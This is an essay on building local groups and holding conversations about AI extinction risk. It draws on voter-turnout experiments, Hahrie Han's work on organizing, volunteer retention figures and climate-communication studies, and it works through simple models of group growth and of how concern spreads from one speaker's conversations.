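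### Groups that teach and groups that talk

University groups mostly prepare students to work on AI safety. In August 2026, the Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia held an interest meeting and took applications for two introductory fellowships, one in AI safety and one in AI policy. The policy fellowship is the natural choice for a student who doesn't program. The group also offers research opportunities, mentors and routes into careers. A group like this has much less to offer a 45-year-old school nurse who doesn't want a career in AI safety.

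Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities* is a directory of many kinds of groups. One meets every two weeks to discuss papers and essays on AI safety, which can be difficult for a beginner.

Discussion groups require the least commitment. The Secular Humanists of the Lowcountry scheduled a 90-minute discussion at a public library in North Charleston, South Carolina (Lowcountry Humanists, *Is AI going to kill us all?*, 2026). A club in Washington was due to discuss superintelligence on a Sunday morning walk (DC Tech Events, *Outdoor Discussion Walk*, 2026). The humanists are a useful model because they already met regularly. Anyone in a book club or congregation can likewise propose AI as the topic for one evening without starting a new group, and not everyone who comes will already be worried about it.

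These evenings rarely lead to political action unless someone plans for it. PauseAI advises film screening hosts to ask the audience to write to or call their representative right afterward.

### Relational organizing

Relational organizing means recruiting people to a cause through those they already know. PauseAI says that the best volunteers are often friends, classmates and co-workers. The method has five steps:

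1. **List contacts.** The organizer writes down everyone they could call without having to explain who they are, then marks those who have shown some interest. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, similarly suggests looking out for acquaintances who are just starting to worry.
2. **Meet one person at a time.** The organizer spends half an hour or so finding out what this person cares about, what they are good at and how much time they have. The invitation should mention the group, because a friend who expected coffee will resent a recruitment interview.
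3. **Make a small request.** PauseAI's example is to invite someone to a welcome meeting at the library at seven the next evening. The person can answer that on the spot.
4. **Follow up.** A text the next day can thank someone who came, or tell someone who didn't when the next meeting is.
5. **Pass on responsibility.** After a few meetings, the newcomer takes over a job, such as booking the room, and then makes a list of their own.

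The last step is the easiest to skip, because doing a job yourself is usually quicker than teaching someone else to do it. But without it, the group can only reach the organizer's own friends. Humans in Control builds its whole structure on this step. In its "snowflake" model, paid staff train volunteers who recruit and lead their own teams.

### How much better friends do than strangers

The best experiments on this are about voting, such as Schein and colleagues' trial of texts between friends. Donald Green and Oliver McClellan (2020) tested a more persistent approach in a pilot with the group Turnout Nation. Volunteer "captains" listed people they knew, and the researchers randomly chose which of them the captains would encourage to vote. Turnout was about 13 percentage points higher among those chosen than among the others listed.

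For strangers, the usual benchmark comes from Green, Mary McGrath and Peter Aronow, who pooled the results of many turnout experiments in 2013.

| Contact | Approximate rise in turnout (points) |
|---|---|
| Repeated encouragement from a friend or relative (Green and McClellan) | 13 |
| One text from a friend (Schein and colleagues) | 8 |
| A canvasser at the door | 2.5 |
| A call from a volunteer | 2 |
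| A mass text or email | Less than 1 |

The gap is large, but these trials covered different elections and voters, and none randomly assigned people to hear from a friend or a stranger. Captains probably listed people they expected to listen. The pilot was also small, so 13 points is probably too high. Betsy Sinclair, Margaret McConnell and Melissa Michelson came closer to a direct comparison and found that canvassers working in their own neighborhoods raised turnout more than those from elsewhere.

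Voting also takes an hour or so, whereas joining a group means giving up an evening every month with no end date. Doug McAdam's study of the 1964 Freedom Summer looked at a commitment closer to that. He compared about 700 people who went to Mississippi to register Black voters with about 240 who had been accepted but withdrew. Both sets of applicants believed in the cause with similar conviction, but those who went had more friends among the other volunteers and more experience of activism. This is only a correlation, and the volunteers risked their lives, which few AI groups ask of anyone. Still, it suggests that a worried person with no friends in a group may well not join.

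### Mobilizing and organizing

A local group needs to keep its members active as well as recruit them. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han asked why some local chapters of an association keep many members active while others don't. She compared chapters with high and low participation in similar places, in both an environmental association and an association of doctors.

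Han distinguishes mobilizing from organizing. Mobilizers try to get as many people as possible to act by making the action easy and letting people choose how much to do. Organizers try to turn members into leaders by giving them real responsibility, having them work together, and coaching them afterward. If a state legislature holds a hearing on AI, a mobilizer might email 500 people a link for sending comments. An organizer might ask one member to find five people who will come, then have coffee with her the following week to talk about how it went.

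The most active chapters in Han's study did both. The least active often depended on what she calls "lone wolves", who became experts and did the work themselves. AI risk probably attracts many such people, since someone who has read a lot about it can easily end up writing all the group's letters.

ControlAI's online tools for writing to lawmakers are an example of what Han calls mobilizing. They produce many messages quickly, but people don't learn how to run a meeting by spending a minute on a form.

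Han chose chapters that had already succeeded or failed, so her comparison can't rule out that organizing is easier with keen members. Three field experiments published in 2016 give her better evidence for one part of the argument. Messages that tried to build a relationship with the recipient made people more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings.

### How many people stay

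No AI group appears to have published retention figures. Humans in Control says it is too early to know whether its volunteers will stay. Miller (2026) reports in *One year of PauseAI UK* that about 20 volunteers give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 turn up fairly reliably when asked. A year earlier, Miller had largely run the organization alone. The group has grown, but these figures don't show how many people came once and left.

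Da Rui and Fournes, who work for PauseAI, acknowledge that new groups are fragile. Some ended when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away.

As a rough benchmark for turnover, 21.7 million of the 61.2 million Americans who volunteered in 2006, or 35%, did no volunteering the next year. A single group will usually lose people faster, because someone who switches to another charity still counts as a volunteer in the national figure.

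Matthew Baggetta, Han and Kenneth Andrews found that volunteer leaders in the Sierra Club, an environmental group, gave more time when their team members depended on each other's work, shared it more evenly, and spent less of the team's time in meetings. When Paul Gorski interviewed American racial justice activists who had burned out, many blamed how other activists had treated them, as well as the strain of the cause itself.

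Global AI Community, a network of general AI clubs unrelated to AI risk, requires at least two organizers per chapter to prevent burnout (*Start a Global AI Chapter*).

### How groups fail

The most common failure is probably holding meetings without a task, where people discuss the week's alarming news and leave with nothing to do. For groups with "too much talk and not enough action", PauseAI recommends leaving more time for planning at the end and having each person say what they will do next. Tasks can be small. *Get Involved*, a page for volunteers in AI outreach, lists hosting a discussion, which takes one to two hours, and holding a sign for 15 to 30 minutes.

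A narrow social circle is hard to notice from inside. Groups that recruit from AI safety forums get more people who already agree and often know each other. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that almost no major AI safety organization except PauseAI has tried to build coalitions. But Miller reports that a large share of PauseAI UK's members had never done any grassroots advocacy, so its circle may be wider than outsiders assume.

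Working with other groups can make a march bigger without making anyone in it more concerned about AI risk. In February 2026, PauseAI and Pull The Plug helped organize a march of about 300 people in London. Da Rui and Fournes write that, at a closing assembly, people who had come because of present-day harms converged on the demand for a pause. An attendee disputes this in a comment, recalling that each table only listed its worries and that nobody seemed to change their mind. The attendee was also unhappy that PauseAI's speaker at the march hadn't mentioned extinction.

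Jargon can drive newcomers away without anyone intending it. The discussion under the same post is full of terms like "AGI-aware", "grok" and "xrisk". These are fine on a specialist forum, but at a library meeting, a visitor who doesn't know them has to interrupt or sit there feeling stupid, and many won't come back. One member could have the job of asking "what does that mean?" even when they know the answer.

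Disputes over tactics can do the most damage, because they turn members against each other. In the same discussion, a policy advocate accused the head of PauseAI US of vicious personal attacks on people who deal with AI companies. A PauseAI US employee replied that it was right to tell people that working for those companies is wrong. A local group can decide in advance how it will treat people in public, even though it won't resolve that argument. PauseAI also advises groups to agree on how to make decisions, whether by unanimity, by majority or by leaving them to whoever is running the meeting.

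### Eight people over six months

Suppose that Nina, her cousin Rosa and six others start a group in January. Every month, 15% of the members stop coming. One in four people they invite attends a meeting, and one in three of those visitors joins. These rates are guesses. If nobody recruits, the expected size after six months is

8 × 0.85⁶ ≈ 3.

Each invitation produces 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 of a new member on average, so each member has to make 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 invitations a month to replace the people who leave, however big the group is. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

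| What the group does | Members who stay each month | Visitors who join | Expected members after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits nobody, but loses people only at the national rate for volunteers | 96% | – | 6.4 |
| Recruits nobody | 85% | – | 3.0 |
| Makes 41 invitations in the first month, then stops | 85% | 1 in 3 | 4.5 |
| Makes one invitation per member every month (also 41 in total) | 85% | 1 in 3 | 5.3 |
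| Makes two invitations per member every month | 85% | 1 in 3 | 8.8 |
| Makes one invitation per member every month and looks after visitors | 85% | 2 in 3 | 8.8 |
| Does the same and keeps members longer | 92% | 2 in 3 | 13.2 |

After an initial burst of invitations, a group has about ten members in its first month, but they drift away and nobody replaces them. PauseAI advises recruiting continuously rather than once.

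Doubling the share of visitors who join does as much good as doubling the invitations, and is probably easier to keep up. At two invitations a month, each original member who stays has to find 12 people by the end of June. Many people don't have 12 friends who would spend an evening on AI risk. New members help because they can invite their own friends.

To look after visitors, Rosa might have coffee with each of them within a week and ask what they would like to do. One says he hates politics but can bake, so he brings something to the next meeting, and people are glad to see him. In March, when the senator introduces the testing bill, everyone writes a letter to their own representative before going home. In April, Nina asks a member who joined in February to run the meeting while she sits at the back.

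Handing over the meeting also protects the group if several members leave at once. The table gives averages, but if each of the eight original members has a 15% chance of leaving in a given month, there is about a one-in-ten chance that three or more will leave in the same month. Nina could be one of them, so someone else needs to have a key to the room.

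## Estimating what one person's conversations achieve

Someone who talks about AI risk with friends rarely finds out what effect it had, whereas a local group can count who comes back each month. A simple model gives a rough estimate of what the conversations achieve.

### The spread model

Suppose that a speaker holds n conversations, and that each has a probability p of leaving the listener with a lasting concern they would not otherwise have had. The first round then produces np concerned people on average. If each of them holds m conversations with the same chance of success, each produces R = mp more people. The rounds add up to

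np + npR + npR² + … = np ÷ (1 − R),

as long as R is below 1.

If someone has 20 conversations, each with a 5% chance of success, they produce one concerned person on average. If each concerned person then has four conversations with the same chance of success, R is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, and the average total rises to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 people. The chance that all 20 of the original conversations fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

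The 5% figure is close to the deep canvassing result on immigration, which was about one extra supporter for every 21 conversations. A pessimist could choose 1%. The phone version of deep canvassing gained only about one supporter for every 63 people reached, and the effect of typed conversations about British policy almost vanished within months. The Stanford Woods Institute describes tests in which climate messages had only modest persuasive effects. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts read articles on AI safety, and their concern rose so little that the change could have been chance.

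An optimist could choose 20%, close to the uncontrolled result from canvassing in Trail, British Columbia. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, 60% of the self-selected newcomers raised their estimates. If friends could do as well, and each convert then talked to four people, R would be 2.4 and every adult in the United States would be convinced after about 20 rounds.

Researchers know less about m. In *Closing the concern-action gap through relational climate conversations* (Fine, 2022), 111 American climate activists described what their conversations had led to, and only three mentioned listeners who went on to talk with others. The true number is probably higher, since the answers were open-ended. But TIME reports that people's certainty that climate change is happening does not directly predict how often they discuss it. Being willing to talk doesn't mean people do it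 often, either. In *The Relationship between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage*, 58% of respondents said they would talk to friends about climate change if trained, but only 23% discussed it with family and friends several times a month or more. An estimate of four onward conversations may therefore be too high.

### From concern to political action

Multiplying the total by *a*, the probability that a concerned person acts politically, gives the expected number of people who act. *Evaluation of online training to promote peer diffusion of climate change activism* (Dayton, Scherkoske and colleagues, 2024) cites figures of 64% of Americans highly concerned about climate change and 11% involved in activism, so at most about 17% of highly concerned people are activists. The share is higher among the "alarmed", the most worried group. Fine cites a study that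 classed 8% of Americans as alarmed and active and another 16% as alarmed but not active, so *a* is one in three for this group.

For AI, 5% may be more realistic. In The Argument's poll, only about one in 14 of the voters who thought extinction likely also named AI as a top issue.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations the speaker holds (n) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that each produces lasting concern (p) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
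| Onward conversations per concerned person (m) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| R | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Concerned people in the first round | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Concerned people in all rounds | 0.2 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Chance that a concerned person acts (a) | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| Expected people who act | 0.01 | 0.21 | 6.6 |

The optimistic estimate for 20 conversations is more than 600 times the pessimistic one, so the model doesn't establish how much good they do. In the middle case, a speaker needs about 94 conversations for each extra person who acts. Emailing their own representative would be one certain political act, so the speaker should probably do that first.

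### Where the model breaks down

As R approaches 1, the total becomes very sensitive to small errors in R. Onward talk multiplies the first round by five when R is 0.8, by ten when it is 0.9, and by 100 when it is 0.99. In the optimistic case, raising m from 4 to 4.5 would double the total from 20 people to 40. If R is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the last, so the sum has no limit and the formula no longer applies.

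When R is high, the full effect also takes a long time to build up. If each round takes three months, the optimistic case needs nearly three years to reach 90% of its total. The middle case reaches 90% in two rounds because the first conversations lead to so few others.

The model also assumes an unlimited number of people who aren't yet concerned. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of adults were already at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If the speaker hopes to create that kind of concern, only 27% of listeners can be newly persuaded. The optimistic total then falls from 20 people to 1.4, and the middle one from 1.25 to about 0.3. This limit matters much less if the aim is to make AI risk a priority, since few voters have ranked it as one.

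Friends also tend to know each other, so some conversations will be repeats. If half the people each new speaker approaches have already had the conversation, and hearing it again does nothing, the optimistic total drops from 20 to under 7. But several worried friends may persuade someone whom one could not. In a 2010 experiment, the sociologist Damon Centola put people into artificial online networks and tracked how membership of a health forum spread through them. On average, 54% joined in networks where people's contacts overlapped, compared with 38% in networks with random ties.

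If about 15 of the listeners in the 20 conversations are already concerned, the speaker can instead ask them to do something specific. If each request raised the chance of a political act by five percentage points, somewhat less than a friend's text raised voter turnout, about 0.7 more people would act, over three times the middle estimate. The five points are a guess, but requests don't depend on changing anyone's mind.

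### Whether more concerned people would reduce the risk

The model's output is a number of people. Response efficacy also depends on whether public pressure changes AI policy and whether the new policy makes AI safer, so a speaker could be very good at spreading concern without reducing AI risk.

Some politicians may have noticed the concern. Common Dreams' report on the September poll about AI and the end of humanity also quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen calling for mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime". But one senator's support is far from enough to pass a law, and he may have been responding to the news about Jacob Coxon rather than to voters.

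People who think small contributions matter can reply that the stakes are enormous. Suppose that 100,000 more people taking action would raise the chance of a good safety law by ten percentage points, and that the law would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. If each person contributes equally, the 0.21 people from the middle case raise the chance of the law by about one in 4.7 million. With eight billion people alive, the resulting reduction in extinction risk is equivalent to saving about 17 lives, for perhaps ten hours of conversation.

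Nobody has measured the numbers behind this result. With stakes this large, almost any positive guess produces a large estimated benefit, and the same arithmetic would make many other actions with a tiny chance of helping look worthwhile. A badly designed law could also make things worse. The calculation shows that a small effect on policy could be worth having, but not that these conversations have such an effect.

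A better argument for small contributions is that conversations do things the model leaves out. They can make a subject seem normal. One of Fine's activists thought talking had helped climate change stop being "a doomsday topic only fanatics talk about". Conversations can also prepare people for a decision before it comes up. If a legislature schedules a hearing at a week's notice, someone who has never thought about the issue probably won't write to it at all, but someone who already understands the issue can write that evening.

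The less flattering explanation is that organizations recommend talking because they have little else to offer. Most supporters can't do technical research or draft a bill, but nearly all of them can talk to a friend, and nobody will find out if it doesn't work. One activist in Fine's study described telling people who felt worried and helpless that the most important thing they could do was talk to people they knew. The activist thought they probably did talk more, but found it hard to get them to a hearing or a rally.

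The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* also encourages people to share their views on climate change, but acknowledges that effective examples are hard to find. Its example is a scientist's tweet to more than 65,000 followers, which provides little evidence about the effect of talking with a relative.

Advice to talk with friends and family can be convenient for the organization giving it and still be worth following, particularly if the conversations are pleasant and take little time or effort. The case for talking is weaker when it replaces something more useful, such as ten hours of preparation for a meeting with a legislator.

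### Training people to talk

Climate researchers have tried to raise people's confidence in discussing climate change. According to Dayton and colleagues, Nathaniel Geiger, Janet Swim and John Fraser's *Creating a climate for change* (2017) recruited people based on their concern about climate change and showed them three short videos on its causes and possible solutions. People who learned more felt more able to discuss it, which seemed to explain why they were also more willing to. Tian, Zheng and Sun's *Fostering public climate change discussions from a social interaction perspective* (2023) reports that a natural experiment by Geiger's team linked climate information to higher self-efficacy and more frequent discussion.

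Geiger and Swim then worked with two colleagues on a much longer program for 211 educators at zoos, aquariums and national parks. The year-long program, described in *Untangling the components of hope* (2019), included study groups and weekend retreats. Swim reports in *The Role of Hope in Healing the Earth* (2023) that the educators' average rating of how often they discussed climate change with visitors rose from 2.86 to 4.19 on a scale from 0 (never) to 8 (every day).

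The educators became more determined to talk and learned more ways to do it, but only the second change predicted who would talk more. For AI risk, this suggests that someone who already wants to speak will gain more from practicing a few openings and replies than from encouragement. But the researchers compared the educators only with their own earlier answers, so something else that year may have caused the changes. Talking to visitors was also part of the educators' job.

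Practice seems to help as well. *Experience Matters* (Geiger, Swim and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies with 2,066 participants in total. In one, 192 students talked about climate change in small groups for seven minutes and found it less uncomfortable than they had expected. In another, students discussed either climate change or racism for 90 minutes. Two weeks later, they expected to feel less discomfort discussing the same topic again, especially if it had been new to them. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the researchers attribute the change to higher self-efficacy. These results are about how students expected to feel, and don't show that they went on to talk more.

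Dayton and colleagues measured the conversations people had after taking a short online course, in a randomized trial with 622 American adults in August 2022. Half took a course on talking to friends and family about climate activism, which had four modules of two- to three-minute videos and ended with a plan for their next conversation. The other half took a similar course on COVID-19 vaccination.

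A month later, people who had taken the climate course had 38% lower odds of finding it difficult to start such a conversation. If 40% of the other group found it difficult, about 29% of the climate group would have. But the course had no detectable effect on whether people had talked about climate action in the past month, or on their own activism. Of those who took it, 91% had been satisfied and 80% had said it prepared them to talk, but a month later only half could recall which course they had taken.

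The trial can't rule out a small effect on talking, and longer training may work better. But it shows that people can become more confident and still say nothing. The published studies may also underrepresent failed attempts, because researchers are less likely to publish them.

Larger Us, a British organization, trains people to hold climate conversations. Margolis writes in *Climate conversations* that its trainees feel significantly better able to talk, but that the effect of their later conversations is hard to evaluate. Larger Us also commissioned a review, which its head describes in *Let's Talk!*. The review found that conversations can change attitudes and norms, but that their effect on how people vote nationally is "likely zero". There wasn't enough evidence to say whether conversations make people care more about an issue, which is the change that matters most for AI risk.

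### Whether people believe that talking helps

No published survey appears to have asked people whether they think talking about AI risk does any good. The closest evidence is again about the environment. Tian and colleagues asked 1,169 people in China whether discussing environmental topics could change the views and behavior of their family and friends. People who thought it could discussed these topics more often. But this belief no longer predicted how often people discussed them once the researchers accounted for self-efficacy and how much respondents' family and friends discussed such topics.

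That may mean people talk because they feel able to and because others around them do, whether or not they expect results. However, the measure of other people's talk overlaps heavily with the outcome, because someone who often discusses the environment with their family will also say that their family often discusses it. This overlap could hide an effect of believing that talk helps, and a one-time survey can't show what causes what.

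The activists in Fine's study were mostly hopeful about their conversations, though only 9% called them "very" effective at achieving their goals. Half thought they had affected listeners' views fairly strongly or greatly, and 35% thought the same about listeners' actions. Activists who had concluded that talking was useless had probably stopped doing it, and many of the rest spoke mainly with people who already agreed. 37% named conversations as a central reason they had become activists themselves. A rare success can therefore matter a lot, but this figure doesn't show how many conversations failed.

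### The danger of overselling

In the middle case, more than a third of speakers would hold 20 conversations without giving anyone a lasting concern about AI risk. Telling people that their conversations will change the world may get them to start, but someone who expected success could then decide that they are bad at talking, which lowers self-efficacy, or that talking is pointless, which lowers response efficacy. If Witte's model is right, a frightened person who reaches either conclusion may start avoiding the subject.

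No study appears to have tested this sequence, but parts of it are familiar to climate activists. In Fine's survey, 57% said conversations made it easier to stay involved, and 2% said they made it harder. Some activists described despair or exhaustion, and one found conversations depressing when they led to no action. In Dayton's trial, 4% of those who took the climate course said afterward that they didn't think they could make a difference.

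False reassurance is a poor way to encourage people. Swim's preliminary review found that people who were hopeful because they saw no problem were less engaged with climate change, while those who felt able to respond were more engaged. Experiments on hope found only a small effect, so even well-founded encouragement may not achieve much. Climate Access's *What you need to know about the changing climate conversation* warns against sounding unrealistically optimistic and suggests that some people may prefer to face a threat despite the odds.

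An honest invitation to have these conversations could say, "It'll probably be less awkward than you expect. Most people won't change their minds, but one of them might do something." This may persuade fewer people to speak up than a promise of bigger results would. But if self-efficacy, or people's confidence that they can have the conversation, matters more than the results they expect, as Tian and colleagues' survey suggests, the difference may be small.

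### Judging progress after three months

Larger Us has trainees set conversation targets for six weeks and discuss each week how they got on. One person can do something similar with a friend, or write a line about how each conversation went. The table lists signs to look for after three months.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to discount |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker has raised AI risk with several people and finds it easier | Self-efficacy has grown | Feeling ready but not talking |
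| A listener brings the subject up again without prompting | The concern may have lasted | Agreement on the day |
| A listener has discussed it with someone else | Onward talk is happening | A promise to mention it |
| A listener has emailed a representative or gone to a meeting | Concern has led to action | "Someone should do something" |
| Friends still call as often as before | The subject hasn't strained the friendship | Politeness at the time |

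Three months is too short to judge persuasion by counting the people persuaded. Someone who holds 12 conversations, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 54% chance of persuading nobody. Responses to specific requests are more informative. If one in five worried friends would agree to a request, ten refusals in a row would happen only about 11% of the time, so they are a good reason to try a smaller request or ask different people. Someone who meant to talk and hasn't yet could choose one person and a day.
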